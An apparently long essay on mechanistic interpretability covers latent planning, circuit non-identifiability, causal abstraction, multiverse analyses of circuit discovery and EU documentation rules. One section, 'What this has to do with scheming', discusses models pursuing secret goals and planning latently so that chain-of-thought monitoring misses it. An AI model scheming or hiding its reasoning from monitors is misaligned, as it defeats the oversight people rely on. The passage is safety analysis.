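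Williams looks for five features of human intentions. An intention directs behaviour, whereas a belief is meant to match how things are. It can concern the distant future as well as the next second. It can be as abstract as getting a well-paid job or as specific as a dance step. It involves commitment, and it leads to further planning, since someone who intends to travel next summer has to buy a ticket at some point.

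He applies these to the "rabbit" items in Claude and to function vectors, which are internal states that make a model perform a general task. For example, if researchers inject the function vector for opposites while a model processes the word "common", it answers "rare". Williams thinks there is a fairly strong case that both kinds of state can be directed at the future, vary in how abstract they are and play a role in planning. He finds some evidence that they direct behaviour, but whether they do depends partly on what "function" means. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. If a model learned its "rabbit" items while predicting other people's text, guiding its own writing may be only a side effect of what training selected them for.

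Williams thinks these states fall furthest short on commitment. An intention settles a choice between conflicting desires, and people don't usually reopen the choice without a reason. They also avoid forming conflicting intentions, such as to meet a friend for lunch and to leave town that morning.

The couplet gives some grounds for this doubt. At the line break, Claude had active items for two endings, and the line could have only one. That resembles two competing desires more than a decision. The model may have settled on "rabbit" by the time it wrote "like", and the choice then lasted to the end of the line. But the choice would have lasted even if nothing in the model resisted changing it, because a transformer doesn't revise the activations at earlier words as it writes, so whatever it stored at the line break stays available.

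Some researchers look for intentions in behaviour instead. In 2024, Ward and co-authors formally defined an agent's intention in terms of its reasons for making a decision, and they used this definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. This approach suits long tasks, where a researcher can change the circumstances and see what the agent still tries to bring about. By itself, it can't establish where in the network an intention is, or whether the intention corresponds to a single internal state.

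### What this has to do with scheming

The choice between a thin and a thick notion of planning matters because of scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. Developers can catch some scheming by reading a model's chain of thought. A model capable of latent planning, or planning without writing anything down, might leave no such evidence, so Hanna and Ameisen think latent planning is worth monitoring.

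A thin definition of planning makes monitoring possible. Researchers can write it down before an experiment, apply it to many models and get a negative result, as Nainani and colleagues did with Gemma. Hanna and Ameisen could report that planning improves with size only because their definition let them measure it in each model. They could not have tracked planning if they had waited for a test of everything people mean by the word.

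The case for a thick definition is that scheming takes much more than knowing how a line of verse will end. A scheming model would have to keep the same goal from one situation to the next, choose among ways of pursuing it, and hide what it was doing. None of the couplet experiments tests these abilities. Someone who reads that "Claude plans ahead" and concludes that it could scheme has gone from a claim that uses the third definition in the table to one that requires more than the fifth.

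Thin planning isn't necessary for scheming either. Hanna and Ameisen cite experiments in which researchers induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their chains of thought, so those models did at least part of their planning in writing. Evidence of latent planning bears only on how much of a scheme a model could work out without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex latent planning in the Qwen models, but they expect it to increase with model size, and the largest one they studied has only 14 billion weights.

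## What counts as the mechanism when several fit

People who say that a model plans a rhyme usually also say how it does so. Philosophers of science call this "how" a mechanism, meaning a set of organised parts whose activities together produce a phenomenon. In a bicycle brake, the parts are a lever, a cable and two pads, and the phenomenon is that the wheel slows when the rider squeezes the lever. Interpretability researchers also use the word in this causal sense. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that saying a circuit computes a function is a claim about causes inside the model. The mechanism in a neural network is harder to identify than the one in a brake, because several mechanisms can fit the same evidence.

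### Choosing the phenomenon and the level

Researchers have to specify the phenomenon a mechanism produces before they can look for the mechanism, and their choice affects which parts they include. In GPT-2 small, the Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying of names when researchers knock out the Name Movers. These backup heads belong to the mechanism if the phenomenon is the model's ability to find the indirect object even after damage. If the phenomenon is only how the intact model does the task, there is a case for leaving them out.

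The level of description matters too. Suppose a tiny hand-built network computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The first neuron outputs a + b. The second outputs a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The network's answer is the first neuron minus twice the second, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 when one input is on and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are.

In arithmetic terms, the first neuron counts how many inputs are on. Logic gates have only two values, so they can't represent a count of 0, 1 or 2. Someone describing the neuron as a logic gate could label it "at least one input is on" or "both inputs are on", depending on whether they treat a count of 1 as true or false. The network is the same in both cases, so the ambiguity comes from the chosen level of description.

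### Two algorithms for one task

Exclusive-or can also be written in logic gates in more than one way. Here are two:

- Either but not both: (a or b) and not (a and b)
- One without the other: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Output of both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
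| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always produce the same outputs, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, the two intermediate values are both 1 in "either but not both" and both 0 in "one without the other". Researchers can look for this difference inside a network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether looking inside a network is enough to pick out one explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They trained networks on exclusive-or and other logic gates, using networks small enough that they could list and check the possible explanations. Each explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network, and researchers can look for either one first.

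If they start with the location, they look for a circuit that does the task by itself. Its circuit error is

1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the full model agree) / (all inputs)

They then label each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate, choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The labels form a consistent mapping if running the network one step and then translating the result into 0s and 1s gives the same result as translating first and then applying the gate.

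If researchers start with an algorithm, they search the network for neurons that behave like its variables. They test a candidate neuron with an interchange intervention. On the input (1, 1), "either but not both" outputs 0. If researchers replace the value of "a and b" with its value on (1, 0), which is 0, the output becomes 1. They then make the same swap in the network by copying the activation of the neuron that supposedly holds "a and b" from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1). If they have the right neuron, the network should also output 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With four possible inputs, there are 16 swaps to try for each variable.

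### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting from circuits, they found 85 with no error, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from algorithms, they tried only two candidates and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each candidate. They did not count nested versions of the same mapping separately.

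Their appendix lists some of the explanations for another network of the same size, which helps explain why the counts are so large. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. A neuron in this circuit computes "not both" if the boundary between 0 and 1 is set at −0.003, and "neither" if it is set at 0.321. Its activation must therefore have at least three levels, lowest when both inputs are on and highest when neither is. The hand-built network had the same ambiguity, and a description that allowed three values would remove it.

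The number of algorithms that fit also depends on when two algorithms are considered different. The researchers tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or on this network, and four had perfect mappings. All four are built from "a or b" and "a and b", or their negations. One is "either but not both", another is the same formula with 0 and 1 swapped in the middle steps, and the other two add a redundant step. None has the form "one without the other". Someone who ignored the differences among the four could say the search found a single algorithm, but its location would still be uncertain because either of two neurons could hold "a or b".

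When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits and any gate spread over several neurons.

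Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fit, at least up to four gates. The researchers had expected this, because a network with more tasks should have fewer neurons to spare for each. This is a reason to hope that language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, are less ambiguous than these networks.

The toy networks differ from language models in almost every other way too, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that the problem can persist with more realistic data, though those layers were only three neurons wide. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that real models often have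 alternative circuits for low-confidence answers, and less often for high-confidence ones.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Interchange interventions are the main test in a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables under which changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

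In a language model, a variable rarely sits in one neuron, so researchers look for it in a different set of coordinates. They apply a reversible map φ to the activation h, replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, and then reverse the map:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some coordinates taken from φ(h_other))

A method called distributed alignment search trains φ until the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers usually require φ to be linear.

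The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this requirement. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without it, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that for any given output, each layer has some setting that produces it. Roughly, φ can then act as a lookup table. It identifies which input an activation came from, assigns whatever value the algorithm needs, and returns an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

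The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used the indirect object identification task and an algorithm with one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. On Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

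A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore depends heavily on which maps are allowed. That choice also affects claims about where a variable is. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, the variables were hard to find in the third layer using linear maps but could be found in every layer using nonlinear ones.

Linear maps are a defensible choice if models store the relevant information linearly, but whether they do is one of the things researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps because these maps' accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely, though they say they can't justify this preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the maps learned part of the task themselves, a problem that also arises with flexible probes.

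Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input is a more promising restriction. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that captures the model's own variable should pass this test, unlike a lookup table. Researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be, since the maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names.

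Even with restricted maps, strict causal abstraction is all-or-nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation but says this requirement makes partial explanations hard to reason about.

### Patches that open a new route

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing an activation along one direction can make a model behave as if a variable had changed, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

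One example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third passes x on.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and researchers patch in a value from a run on the input 5. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first neuron's value differs between the two runs, and this patch adds part of that difference to the second neuron, activating it and changing the output. Researchers who looked only at the output would conclude that both patches had located where the network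 stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They searched an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. The table compares the effects of patching this direction with those of patching a direction in the residual stream. A 100% fall in the logit difference means that the patched model gives both names the same logit on average, and a larger fall means that it gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

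| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

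Removing the part of a patched direction that has no effect on the output should make little difference to the patch's effect. This held in the residual stream, but in the MLP layer the removal eliminated most of the patch's effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an interpretability illusion. The patch activated a dormant route instead of one that the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that the third neuron carries x. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the third neuron also fails the test.

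Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that the labels in this example are artificial. If you rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes over the role of the third neuron. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Their argument therefore relies on a choice, though a reasonable one, to describe the mechanism at the level of the architecture's components.

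The two groups also interpret the 4.2% differently. Wu and colleagues take it as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6% of the time and their own studies often reach much higher interchange accuracies, such as about 85% for a larger model. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often share one signal. If three components each shifted the logit difference by half, together they would reliably change the answer, though none could do so alone.

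The deeper disagreement is about what the MLP layer does when nobody intervenes. Wu and colleagues compare the three-neuron network to the sum x − x + x, which can be read as copying x in two ways. On this view, the patch reveals a real causal structure whose effects usually cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it unlikely, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of cancelling signals.

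Méloux and colleagues think researchers can resolve the dispute by saying what they want from an explanation, since the method that Wu and colleagues defend still helps to predict and control the model. That resolves part of the dispute, because a dormant route may be enough for someone who wants to control GPT-2's output. But a mechanism has to produce the phenomenon, so a route that is inactive on ordinary sentences can't be the mechanism by which GPT-2 completes them. Researchers who use patching often don't state their assumption that the route they found is active on ordinary sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists this among the assumptions they should disclose, along with the assumption that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.

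### Narrowing the choice

The simplest way to choose among explanations is to prefer the one with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different algorithm, and sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. The sparsest circuit may also omit real parts of the network, such as GPT-2's backup heads, which are redundant in normal use.

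Another approach is to tighten the causal tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* adds that patching a set of components shows that changing them is enough to shift the output on average. It doesn't show that the model needed them for a particular answer, or that no other components could have the same effect. Researchers can get closer to showing that the model needs the components by also disrupting them in a normal run, but showing that they are the only ones that would work requires ruling out the alternatives.

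In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* found that about half could be read as going beyond their evidence, often by calling a result "the circuit". The study judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects how claims are worded more than how often they are wrong.

The same paper recommends that researchers state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. This works well for the exclusive-or network in the appendix. All 24 interpretations of the circuit and all four formulas use the distinctions "neither" and "both", or their opposites, in the first hidden layer. A report could claim this and leave open which later gates combine the distinctions.

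Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues point to a 2024 framework by Vilas and colleagues that borrows this idea from cognitive neuroscience. The appendix suggests this would help. The interchange tests always place "a and b" or its opposite in the same neuron, while half of the 24 interpretations appear to give that neuron the other role. Requiring the two methods to agree would rule out those interpretations and leave the other 12.

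The last option is to accept more than one mechanism. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This option is easiest to defend if an explanation only has to be useful. But it can't be defended by saying that different explanations serve different purposes, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the way of simplifying the network fixed. The same defence failed for dictionaries that differ only in their random seed.

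How much the choice between explanations matters depends on how people use them. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs of the exclusive-or network can use any of the 45,543 explanations. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know whether another part of the network can take over. A developer who deleted GPT-2's Name Movers, believing them to be the whole mechanism, would change very little, because the backup heads would do the copying.

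## How much defensible choices of method change the reported circuit

Méloux and colleagues listed the possible explanations for their exclusive-or networks, but a language model has far too many to list, so researchers run a search that returns a single circuit. The search has many settings, which differ between published studies. Researchers can measure how much the circuit depends on these settings by changing them and rerunning the search.

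Most automated searches treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head's three inputs count separately. A circuit is a subset of these edges. To test a circuit, researchers usually leave the signals on its edges alone and replace the signals on all the others.

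### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between the names Mary and John, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They identified six choices involved in calculating such a score, including whether to replace a node's whole output or only the signal on a single edge, and what to replace it with. The seven earlier studies they compared had each used a different combination of these choices.

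Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the scores. With the word positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median rose well above 100%, so the circuit alone usually gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Replacing signals at every position lowered the scores.

The score even depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% if you average first. If you calculate a percentage for each sentence first, you get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. For a few sentences the percentage was in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. Miller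 and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Some of these choices are technical. For example, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by replacing edges. Other choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues give an example of a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit if researchers replace this signal with zeros, because that destroys the information, but not if they replace it with the signal from another input, because that changes nothing.

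An earlier study concluded that three search methods failed to recover the correct circuit in this model. The methods replaced signals with those from other inputs, but the study's "correct" circuit assumed replacement with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The benchmark rested on an unstated conceptual choice about whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

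### Running every defensible analysis

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied many more settings at once. This is a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat a study under every combination of defensible choices and report how much the results vary. It addresses the problem that researchers can make almost anything look significant if they can choose freely among analyses without disclosing the choice.

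Mahale varied seven aspects of circuit discovery for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. He took every setting from a published implementation and fixed the plan before the main run. The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings, but every run with one of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the other 8,279 found none that met the required threshold.

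To decide when two circuits support the same claim, Mahale wrote a fixed rule that turns each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might give a regulator. The statement names the part of the network where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements:

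F = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, and n is the number that led to a given statement. Suppose three of five analyses lead to "early layers" and two to "late layers". Then F = 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Counting gives the same result, since six of the ten possible pairs differ.

For GPT-2, the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum possible rate of about 89% for nine statements. Two circuits typically shared only 4% of their combined edges. Holding the evaluation metric constant, the most influential setting, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%.

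The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, is that the behaviour is in the early layers and the circuit is distributed. The next, from 28.5%, is that the behaviour is in the late layers and the circuit is sparse. The two statements mostly concern circuits of very different sizes, though Mahale describes them as contradictory. The counts imply that at least 2,067 of the 3,107 circuits behind the first statement have 10,000 edges, almost a third of the graph, while many other circuits have only 10. Even a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP, and always gets the first statement. For large circuits, "early layers" may therefore reflect the rule that assigns the statements more than what the search found.

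Circuit size accounts for much of the instability. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching size had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the circuits found by the searches agree more than chance would predict. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always got the same statement, but at each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs got different statements when the statement included the size class.

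The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. About half of the surviving analyses use the same metric, because few circuits met the threshold on the other three.

A more serious weakness is that many of the circuits barely do the task. Their accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the analyses ended with a circuit of 10 edges. The settings are defensible in the sense that someone has published them, but few researchers would present a circuit as an explanation of the task if it chose the right name only about half the time.

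### Different circuits, same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They extracted 75 circuits, varying how common the words were. On average, circuits for words of different frequency shared 37% to 76% of their edges, depending on the model.

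Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one word-frequency range also helped with the other ranges. When Makou and colleagues added these edges to the ones common to all conditions, the gain in accuracy on the other ranges was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own range. Someone who compared only the edges might therefore wrongly conclude that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

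They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. This time, the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

The GPT-2 and Pythia studies disagree partly because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept one main search method and its settings fixed, while Mahale also changed the search settings. The Pythia circuits were also more accurate. In all but the smallest model, each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the words used to find it.

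Mahale used faster methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Makou and colleagues tried such a method at the same circuit sizes, and in all but the smallest model its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. Some of the variation on GPT-2 may therefore come from searches that failed to find a working circuit.

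Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits can't all be doing the same job. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but chance would produce almost all of this agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The Pythia circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model, but accurate circuits often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, two such circuits that are each right 92% of the time would agree on about 85% of examples. The circuits also succeed on each other's inputs, which is better evidence that they do the same job. Whether that makes them the same mechanism is a conceptual choice, because someone could also require them to make the same mistakes.

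Accurate circuits for the same task can also share few edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two. Because the search was designed to find such a pair, the result shows that very different accurate circuits exist in GPT-2, but not how often an ordinary search would return them.

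### Enough for a behaviour or necessary for it

Researchers looking for the circuit behind a behaviour may want either the parts that are enough to produce it or the parts it can't do without. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a toy circuit. Its output is B₁ + B₂, where B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are both on, and B₂ is 1 if at least one of A₃ and A₄ is on. With all four inputs on, the output is 2.

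The smallest sets of inputs that preserve this output contain A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. The smallest sets whose removal brings it down to 0 contain A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂, so the two criteria never give the same three inputs.

The reported circuit also depends on the direction of the experiment. Most circuit searches start with all the inputs on and switch them off one at a time. Only A₁ and A₂ then seem to matter, because A₃ and A₄ can each make up for the loss of the other. If researchers instead start with all the inputs off and switch them on one at a time, only A₃ and A₄ seem to matter.

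The same distinction affects the most influential setting in Mahale's study, the evaluation metric. Two of the four metrics are sufficiency, which usually measures how well the selected parts work alone, and comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much the model loses without them. 78% of the analyses using sufficiency found no circuit that met the threshold, compared with 0.3% of those using comprehensiveness. Some of the 10-edge circuits may have passed because removing them disrupts the task, even though they can't do it alone.

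Two analysts can choose different metrics and both be right if they are answering different questions. But differences in metric can't explain all the instability, since 59.4% of pairs using the same metric still led to different statements.

Choosing what to replace an activation with can also involve an unstated conceptual choice. One experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested Qwen3-0.6B on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect.

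The two results are compatible because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city. The neurons belong to the mechanism if it includes everything the answer depends on, but not if it includes only what makes the model answer Paris rather than Stockholm.

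The two methods sometimes agree. A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. In Qwen3-1.7B, swapping in values from a different question did about as much damage as zeroing. Both experiments were small, with 20 questions about capitals and 20 two-step questions.

Most of the settings in Mahale's study can involve an unstated question of this sort. The flip rate is 73.2% before any setting is held fixed, and the table shows the rate when researchers compare only analyses that share one setting.

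| What Mahale varied | Flip rate once fixed | Conceptual question it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | Must the circuit be enough for the behaviour or necessary for it? |
| How to replace a signal | 70.1% | Does the circuit include parts that do the same thing on every input? |
| Search objective | 70.2% | Which aspect of the model's output does the circuit have to explain? |
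| Threshold | 70.7% | How much of the behaviour can the circuit leave out? |
| Sentences that supply the replacements | 70.9% | Is the task to choose the right name, or also to predict that a name comes next? |
| Version of the prompt | 72.3% | Does the claim cover more than one wording? |
| Random seed | 73.1% | None |

The random seed only determines which sentences the researchers sample, so a larger sample would reduce its effect without anyone having to decide what "circuit" means. The other six involve both technical and conceptual choices. For example, researchers can agree that a replacement method is too noisy and still disagree about whether the circuit should include constant signals.

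Settings that strongly affect the circuit may have little effect on the statement. The combination of replacement method and replacement sentences explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either one barely lowered the flip rate. The metric explained less than 1% of that variation, yet fixing it lowered the flip rate most.

### What EU documentation would require

Mahale modelled the statements on documents that the EU's AI Act requires. High-risk AI systems must have technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 11*). The provider must prepare it before the system goes on the market, and it must enable authorities to assess whether the system complies (*Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, a copy of the Act on the legal website Prighter). The contents listed in Annex IV include the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and the key design choices with their rationale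 and assumptions (text published by the European Commission).

None of these passages requires a circuit, and a provider could probably describe a system's general logic by explaining how it was designed to work. But if a provider submits a circuit as evidence, the authorities need to know whether another competent analyst would have reached a compatible conclusion.

Mahale proposes that the provider list the defensible settings, run the analysis under all of them, and publish the rule that turns circuits into statements. A statement is acceptable if at least a share 1 − α of the analyses produce it, where α is the share of disagreeing analyses the authorities will tolerate. The loosest threshold Mahale considers is 80%, but only 41.1% of the analyses produced the most common statement about GPT-2.

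The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions that affect them. Mahale wrote simpler statements for these explanations, and the simplest had only two possible versions. The more common version still fell short, at 72.9%.

According to Mahale, an advantage of this test is that regulators don't have to decide which setting is correct. But someone still has to decide which settings to list. A provider could pass by listing very few, or by making the statement so vague that every circuit fits it. Listing more settings isn't always better, because some of them answer different questions.

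Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it tells regulators that a particular circuit causes the software to rank people with employment gaps lower. The regulators want to know whether deleting the circuit would stop this. Evidence that the circuit can produce the lower rankings by itself doesn't answer their question, however many analysts agree on it, because another part of the model might produce them once the circuit is gone. The company would first have to state that it claims the circuit is necessary, then report how much the result varies across the settings that test that claim.

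## What makes an explanation good enough

The regulators in the hiring example want to know what would happen if the company deleted the circuit. A scientist studying the same software might want to know how it ranks applicants. An explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other, even if both accept every experiment behind it, because they judge explanations by different standards.

One standard is truth. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that an explanation should match the steps the model actually takes. Another standard is usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes judging research by whether it helps with a stated task. The table lists these and four other standards, and some researchers hold several.

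| Standard | Who holds it | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth to the model's causal structure | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Compare the explanation's intermediate steps with the model's activations |
| Prediction of new behaviour | Google DeepMind, as a test of understanding | Check predictions on cases that nobody used to build the explanation |
| Control over behaviour | Williams and colleagues, alongside prediction | Change the parts the explanation names and see whether behaviour changes as intended |
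| Simplicity | Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who treat good explanations as a kind of compression | Count the parts, or the length of the description |
| Human understanding | Barez and colleagues | Compare how well people predict the model with and without the explanation |
| Usefulness for a stated task | Google DeepMind | Measure success at the task against simpler methods |

An explanation can meet one standard and fail another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can always write down every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is true and proves that the network gives the output it does, but it is far too long to help anyone understand why. The explanation "GPT-2 picks the name that appears only once" is short and correctly predicts which of two names the model prefers in almost all of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but it doesn't describe how the model identifies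 that name.

### Matching the model's own steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces, which must meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** It explains the neural network itself, not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling methods around it.
- **Ontic:** It refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause, but there is no aether.
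- **Causal-mechanistic:** It follows a chain of causes from start to finish without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" only states a law. The mechanism is that heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
- **Falsifiable:** An experiment could show that it is wrong.

The definition excludes explanations based on a model's chain of thought. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place these explanations at the level of the system, but don't think they are worthless. They also accept that explaining a network may not explain a system that calls it many times, uses tools or combines several models. This limitation matters more as people use models as agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on many calls to the network and on what its tools return.

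Within these limits, they want explanations to have what they call explanatory faithfulness, the extent to which the intermediate values an explanation describes match the model's activations at each layer over a given set of inputs. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score is weaker because it compares only outputs. For example, the two algorithms for exclusive-or always produce the same outputs, but a network's activations might match the intermediate steps of only one of them.

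To check whether an explanation matches a network, researchers need a way to translate the network's activations into the explanation's terms and a measure of whether the match is close enough. Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible translation can make almost any algorithm for a task fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this point. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. They think this choice depends on what the explanation is for.

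### Whether networks contain explanations

Explanatory faithfulness presupposes that the network contains something for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. On this view, researchers extract explanations that the network already contains rather than inventing them.

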